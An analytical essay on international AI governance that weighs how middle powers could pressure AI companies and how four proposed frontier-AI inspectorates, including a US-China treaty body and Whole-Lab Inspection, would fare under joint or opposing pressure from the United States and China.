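Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, according to an internal UN report cited by the newsletter Regroup Playbook. They disagreed on what to create. Türkiye proposed a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention and Britain a set of global principles, while Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting. More than 30 countries supported a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that AI should stay under "human direction,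 oversight and control" and that countries should explore whether they need a new institution.

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a bolder account by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who write that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. If this is the same document that proposes exploring whether an institution is needed, the leaders have endorsed something much weaker than a commitment to create one. Neither version would commit any government to pay for inspectors or let them in.

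LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to let companies sell AI in their markets only if the companies accept independent audits and tests before release. The governments would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and agree on a common position before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

Aviation offers a precedent for this too. Since the 1990s the United States has refused new services by airlines from countries whose safety oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. The threat works because airlines want American passengers. In AI, however, the middle powers would have to refuse access to companies from countries stronger than themselves. Regroup Playbook also recommends ICAO as a model for AI, but because it sets shared technical standards and leaves enforcement to national regulators.

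Suppose an American developer earns 30 per cent of its revenue in five markets that require inspection: 15 in the EU, 6 in Japan, 4 in India, 3 in South Korea and 2 in Brazil. Opening its data centres to inspectors would cost it the equivalent of 10 per cent of revenue, mostly through the risk of losing trade secrets, so it would accept inspection rather than lose all five markets. If Washington persuades the EU and Japan to drop the requirement, only 9 per cent of revenue is at stake, which is less than the cost of inspection, and the developer can refuse. The figures are invented, but a real coalition would probably also depend on two or three large members, and the great powers would know which ones to press.

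Either government could also cite national security and forbid its AI companies to admit inspectors. China forbade its airlines to comply with the European law even though the charge was small, and the American law gave the transport secretary a similar power. Under such a ban, losing the middle powers' customers would hurt a company without getting inspectors in, although it would give the company a reason to lobby its own government.

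A market rule also covers only what companies sell. A developer could submit its public model for testing and reserve a stronger one for its own research or for the military, the uses that two powers hiding violations would most want to keep secret. Middle powers could demand more, for example by buying AI services only from companies whose training sites the inspectorate had visited. That would put less pressure on Chinese developers, since many of them publish their models for anyone to download and earn little from foreign customers.

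### Machines, factories and sites

Middle powers have a more unusual source of leverage in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other equipment and materials that chip factories need. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, including Nvidia's. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the fast memory that AI chips use.

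These countries have already used much of this power against China. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer, but it let the licence lapse under American pressure. ASML never delivered the machine, so the Netherlands can't now threaten to withhold it. A threat against the United States would be real but very hard to carry out. ASML's machines contain important American parts, including light sources made in California, so Washington could stop the company's production in return. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. It also has no seat at the UN, and China would probably object to its joining an inspectorate. Even a successful embargo would work slowly, since the chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep running.

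Countries that host data centres could give inspectors more direct access. Malaysia or a Gulf state could let inspectors into a building on its own territory without asking Washington or Beijing, and could make inspection a condition of planning permission or a power connection. This would cover American companies' foreign sites and some of the computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad. The host would risk losing the investment to a less demanding neighbour, and the United States could threaten to stop licensing chip exports to it. If several hosts adopted the same condition, the companies would have fewer places to move.

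Support from other countries and the public would not get inspectors into the laboratories in California, Beijing or Hangzhou, where developers keep their strongest models and the records of how they trained them. The middle powers could point out that an American site had refused a visit, but they could seldom tell what its chips had been used for.

### The cost of defying both powers

Many middle powers depend on the United States for security and on China for trade, and some depend on both for security. South Korea, for example, wants American troops on its territory and wants China to restrain North Korea. When the two powers disagree, such a country can sometimes turn to one for help against the other, but it cannot do so when they apply pressure jointly.

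The Netherlands learned how exposed it was to Chinese pressure in the autumn of 2025. The Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner was moving the company's technology and production to China. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finished in China. The chips were cheap and simple, but European carmakers soon warned that production lines would stop without them. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after seven weeks. Only China was pressing the Dutch, and over a single company, while Washington had its own concerns about Nexperia's owner. The Dutch might have given way sooner if Washington had also wanted them to.

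Dependent countries can still resist pressure, as 49 states did when they voted against postponing the shipping charge despite American threats. Middle powers could agree in advance to replace lost dues, share the cost of trade retaliation and respond together to a penalty against any one of them. The EU has had a law for answering economic coercion since 2023, but it has been slow to use it, and retaliation doesn't hurt all its members equally. A promise to share costs would be most believable if governments paid into a fund before anyone needed it.

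Public opinion affects how long a government will bear those costs. In the ICC's case, lawyers and campaigners have helped keep the dispute going inside the United States, where Human Rights Watch counts seven federal lawsuits over the sanctions. China's courts would be very unlikely to hear a similar challenge. AI companies' staff could also influence opinion. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading laboratories signed a letter in 2026 asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development, according to Regroup Playbook. If an inspectorate reported an undeclared training run and Washington denied it, some of those employees could judge whether the report was plausible.

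Most voters would not defend the inspectorate. The public can follow Duterte's trial at the International Criminal Court through witnesses, victims and the accused, but a finding about unexplained power use in Guizhou would rest on logs that the inspectorate had to keep confidential. A government in Tokyo or Brasília would have to ask its exporters to accept losses over that finding. This would be easier if a hidden AI system had already damaged a hospital or a power grid in that government's own country.

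## How would the AI inspectorates now proposed behave under joint pressure?

Other countries can defend an inspectorate more easily if its rules give them leverage, such as a vote, a share of the funding or control over a site. The main proposals for overseeing frontier AI differ widely on this. One would put the United States and China in charge of a new international body, while another would let the two states inspect each other's laboratories without such a body. Others would create an agency of American allies that excludes China, or an organisation that certifies national regulators and lets them inspect the companies. None of these exists, so a forecast of how they would behave has to rest on their written rules and the record of older inspectorates.

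### A body founded by the United States and China

The most complete proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

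The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in roughly a week. Anyone with more computing power than those 16 chips would have to keep their chips in a declared building that inspectors could visit.

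An Executive Council would run the system, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It would set policy and adopt a budget paid by its own members. It would also appoint a director-general, whom it could recall, for a four-year term renewable once. Every positive decision would need consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff organisation under the director-general. Scher and colleagues say the council emulates the nuclear inspectorate's board, but that board has 35 members and no vetoes. The council could invite other countries to join its discussions, but they would have no vote and no contribution to withhold.

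The two founders would also supply many of the inspectors. Any run between the two limits, in any member country, would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors, so either side could block a run at a university in São Paulo. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The technical body would collect declarations, choose the methods and coordinate the visits, but it would rely mainly on national intelligence services to find hidden sites.

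Article X adds separate American and Chinese verification efforts. The technical body must give both of them everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, and no other member has that right. While the two governments distrust each other, this makes it hard for a director-general who favours one to deceive the other. But if they agreed to keep something quiet, the remaining members would know only what the two chose to release. The director may publish details when this might reduce the chance of human extinction, but either power could veto the decision. The director could avoid a veto by publishing before either power could use it. Both powers would presumably have to consent to recalling the director afterwards, though either could block a second term.

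Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection goes ahead only if every council member agrees. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which they took the idea, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft does not require a council member to stand aside when it is the accused, so China could block a challenge inspection in Guizhou or a ruling by the council that it had broken the treaty. If the council does approve an inspection, the host government has 24 hours to open the site. The inspectors must be acceptable to both the host and the country that asked for the inspection, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

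Penalties depend much less on consensus. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any country outside the treaty. Under Article XII, any member could also take "Protective Actions" against a state, inside or outside the treaty, if it had credible evidence that the state was trying to build superintelligence. These actions range from cyberattacks and seizing chips to military strikes, which are meant as a last resort. The evidence would not have to come from the inspectors, and the member would not need the council's permission to act. The council would review the action afterwards, but the United States or China could block any criticism of its own actions.

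The clause most dangerous to the Gulf laboratory that files its declarations late is in the treaty's definitions, which presume that a project aims at superintelligence if it lacks authorisation and breaks the training limits. Members have to report medium-sized training runs before the runs begin, so a laboratory that reported one a week late could fall under this presumption. An accurate report that the declaration was late might then be enough for the United States and China, so they would not have to demand a false finding.

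Scher and colleagues mainly wanted to help two rivals trust each other enough to stop, not to protect third countries from both. They kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly as the technology changed. They also assume that governments would sign only if they feared superintelligence. If each government still believed that the other's secret project could kill its citizens, each would lose more from mutual silence than it gained from its own violation, and their deal to stay silent would fail in the repeated game. The design is more vulnerable if that fear fades after the treaty takes effect, or if neither government considers the hidden projects dangerous.

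### Inspectors in each other's laboratories

The AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a simpler scheme called Whole-Lab Inspection. The United States and China would send inspectors to work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the buildings, question staff, and read internal messages, code, experiment logs and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. They could also use AI systems to search the records for possible violations. Most companies already keep such records, so the commentary argues that the two governments could start without waiting for tamper-proof monitoring technology.

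Each government would presumably choose and pay its own inspectors. The commentary names no common head, board or budget, so the two sides would hold no votes and issue no joint report. It also has no procedure for third countries, although it would have the main chipmakers disclose their production and sales so that both sides could check for hidden projects. If either government refused access or later withdrew it, the other could respond alone with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs.

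One objection is that inspections would expose companies' secrets to a rival state. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal most of those secrets through staff who change companies, hackers and bribed employees. That is only partly convincing, because a spy has to find the right file and get it out unnoticed, while an inspector with permission to read everything could study it for much longer.

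This proposal's inspectors are officials of the United States and China who report to their own governments. The proposal does not claim to create an independent inspectorate. If the two governments wanted to keep quiet about violations, they could file the reports away without overruling anyone.

### What past agreements did

Rivals usually inspect each other with their own inspectors. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, a short project summary published by Uppsala University, counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In two-party agreements, 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95 per cent) relied on the parties' own inspectors. In agreements with more parties, 53 per cent did, while 26 per cent relied on a body created by the treaty and 21 per cent on an existing outside body.

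Institutions had a larger role when one party suspected another of cheating. They accounted for only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms but nine of the 13 that dealt with challenges. Their inspectors also tended to have access to wider areas, while the parties' own inspectors examined particular items more closely. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters in hostile situations. That is plausible, but 13 is a small number, and the count covers what agreements provide for, not how well those provisions worked. A right to challenge may also go unused, as it did under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

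The team advises giving priority to "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" in the near term, while preparing a multilateral inspectorate for later. This is probably the quickest way to get inspectors into laboratories. But American and Chinese officials would be the first to learn the job, and an international body would later have to borrow them or train its own staff from scratch.

Some bilateral inspections have passed to an international body and others have not. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile bases in 1988, and their work never grew into an international inspectorate. In the 1960s, however, the United States began handing over to the IAEA its inspections of nuclear exports to countries such as Japan. Washington was giving up inspections of other countries, whereas an AI inspectorate that began with mutual visits would need the two governments to give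 up control over inspections of themselves. Once they had a working arrangement of their own, they might see little reason to do so.

### An agency of American allies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expects China to be left out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), posted online in July 2025, describes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. It would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, and inspections would come last. The agency's auditors would visit only the largest data centres, perhaps checking randomly chosen racks of chips for tampering with the remote monitoring.

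Belfield accepts that including every leading country would make it harder for one of them to undercut the others on safety. He still thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, because of the general hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese anger at chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. He does not say who would choose the agency's head, how members would vote or who would pay. He also describes a separate project in which the same allies would build frontier AI together, and he expects Washington to make that project's decisions after consulting the others. The agency would not have to work the same way, but it would have most of the same members.

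Members would put pressure on non-members by restricting chip exports. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, they would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by accepting the rules. Belfield sees a risk that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would resent the restrictions, since both buy many chips and might not have suitable regulators.

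Leaving China out would do little to protect the Gulf laboratory. If Beijing also wanted the laboratory stopped, it would only have to withhold its own chips. Of the two powers, only Washington could press the agency as a member. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would also be members, and the agreement could not work without their companies, so these countries might resist a false accusation more effectively than countries that only sent a delegate to the annual meeting. They would still depend on American protection, however.

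### Certifying countries instead of companies

The oldest of these proposals, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), would have national regulators license companies and carry out most inspections. An International AI Organization would certify countries based on whether they had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them. The model comes partly from civil aviation and partly from the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

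Trager and colleagues leave open whether their proposed organisation should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private bodies. They want its board to include countries with and without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society groups, and suggest reserving places for the most advanced AI states. They do not settle how the board would vote. A group of like-minded governments could pay to set the organisation up, but the governance plan includes no scale of contributions.

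Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. To strengthen enforcement, the organisation could certify only countries that had written these restrictions into their own laws. Penalties would then apply unless governments acted to prevent them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

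The arrangement would treat strong and weak countries differently. The United States and China would have capable regulators of their own, so foreign inspectors would have no routine reason to enter their laboratories. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, which would save money but also bring its staff into the companies' buildings. International inspectors might therefore know a good deal about a laboratory in the Gulf but very little about one in Texas. The system would not cover military AI.

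Trager and colleagues observe that nuclear and aviation bodies have been easier to govern because powerful countries wanted much the same thing from them. With AI, they see divergent interests but also some common ones, such as stopping smaller actors from using AI to threaten the great powers. Such shared interests would make the organisation easier to create, but would also lead the United States and China to press it jointly once it existed.

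### The proposals under pressure

The table applies the five tests to each proposal. The opposed case is an undeclared training run in Guizhou, the joint case is the Gulf laboratory with late paperwork, and the silent case is two hidden runs, one in the United States and one in China. "Absent" means the proposal does not provide for the task. The other entries are judgements, and most depend on details the proposals leave open.

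| Proposal and situation | Stays open | Keeps access | Publishes its own finding | Refuses a false finding | Changes what states do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese body, opposed | Doubtful | Unlikely | Doubtful | Likely | Doubtful |
| US-Chinese body, joint | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| US-Chinese body, silent | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Doubtful | Unlikely |
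| Whole-Lab Inspection, opposed | Doubtful | Doubtful | Absent | Absent | Likely |
| Whole-Lab Inspection, joint | Likely | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Whole-Lab Inspection, silent | Likely | Likely | Absent | Absent | Unlikely |
| Allied agency, opposed | Likely | Absent | Absent | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| Allied agency, joint | Likely | Likely | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Allied agency, silent | Likely | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unlikely |
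| Certification body, opposed | Doubtful | Unlikely | Doubtful | Likely | Doubtful |
| Certification body, joint | Likely | Likely | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Certification body, silent | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |

The US-Chinese body would change most when the powers moved from opposed to joint pressure. In the Guizhou case, the director-general could refuse to sign a false report because Washington would block a recall. In the Gulf case, no council member would block a recall, and the two governments could appoint someone more cooperative. The body would probably still stay open and get into the laboratory. Judged by its budget and number of visits, it would appear to be doing better when its findings were least reliable.

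Whole-Lab Inspection has no independence, but it might do the most to change states' behavior in the opposed case. American officials would probably believe American inspectors who had read the company's own logs, and they could act on the report without persuading a board. Brazil or Japan would have less reason to believe the report, because it would come from one side of the dispute. In the silent case, the inspectors might know more about the violations than any international inspectorate could, but nobody outside the two governments would learn of them.

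In the silent case, a certification body would probably pass the fourth test, but only because its staff would not know they were signing anything untrue. They would see reports from the American and Chinese regulators, and if neither mentioned the hidden runs, they could renew both certificates in good faith. The certificates would then be worthless as evidence about the hidden runs.

In the case of the Gulf laboratory, the same body would have to judge whether the country's regulator is good enough, so governments could press for a harsh assessment without asking anyone to invent a fact. Even with an honest certificate, the laboratory might be unable to buy AI technology, since Trager and colleagues expect exporters to treat certification as necessary but not sufficient. The two powers would have some reason for restraint if, as in Coe and Vaynman's theory, they needed many other countries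 to comply willingly.

The allied agency might be the hardest of the four to keep quiet about a hidden American run, though its entries for access and publication are doubtful at best. Washington would have to silence a body in which other governments had a stake, and Beijing would have no vote there to help it do so. The agency could never inspect the hidden Chinese run, but if it published what it found in Texas, the United States would have less to lose by exposing China. This assumes that Washington let allied auditors into the right building, and the paper doesn't say they could insist on entry.

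### The founders' problem

Any two states that can create an inspectorate together can also change it together, and the draft treaty of 2025 makes this unusually easy. The Executive Council has to send proposed amendments to all the treaty's members and explain the reasons, but the amendments take effect once the council agrees. While the United States and China are the council's only members, they could raise the training limit for everyone, remove the director-general's power to publish or abolish challenge inspections. The treaty's other members could recommend changes, but the council could ignore them. The council would have to invite these members to a review conference every three years, but under the draft the conference could not overrule the council.

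Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule makes the treaty resistant to short-term pressure to weaken it. That is true if only one of the two governments wants to weaken it.

Stricter amendment rules would not prevent the founders from leaving. The draft requires a departing country to give a year's notice and cooperate in removing or disabling its large chip clusters, and it exposes that country to Protective Actions afterwards. These terms are severe for a state that leaves alone, but if both founders left, no member of the original council would remain to supervise them, and no other country could safely use force against either. They could also keep the old treaty in name and move its work to a new one. Scher and colleagues note that governments have replaced treaties of unlimited duration before, as when the World Trade Organization replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs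 and Trade.

Scher and colleagues mention several ways to make leaving the agreement harder. The two powers could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips, or build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They could also move important equipment to third countries, which could seize it if the owner left. The switches would not restrain two governments acting together, since neither would use them against the other. The licences and the equipment held abroad might, but only if the other countries involved were willing to defy both powers at once.

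Defenders of formal rules can reply that rules can be useful even if governments can break them. They force governments to put a request in writing, give reasons and wait, and a joint plan between rivals may not survive the wait. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that the two governments fall out or one of them changes its mind. A plan that takes a month would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving, but one that takes a year would have only a 54 per cent chance. Delay could therefore protect an inspectorate even if nobody could veto the plan. Amending the rules openly would also warn other governments that the inspectorate's later findings deserved less trust.

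However, the founders can often get what they want without using the formal procedure. They can refuse to approve challenge inspections, appoint a cautious director and leave awkward reports unanswered, all without changing the treaty. Randall Stone's account of informal power would predict this. In an emergency, the draft also lets a member attack a suspected project first and publish its explanation as soon as security permits, so the delay would come too late to prevent the damage.

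The reply is fairly strong when the two powers must act visibly, for example by removing a director or rewriting the rules to accuse a third country. It is much weaker against mutual silence, which requires no action. It is also stronger when the change requires someone besides the founders to take part. Allied chip suppliers and the members of a certification body might be able to delay it, but ordinary members under the 2025 draft could do little more than read the explanation.

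Governments could agree on several safeguards in advance. Automatic publication could help against mutual silence between the United States and China. Requiring a broad majority of members to remove the director could help against joint pressure against a third country, and a reserve fund could help if the two countries pressed the inspectorate in opposite directions.
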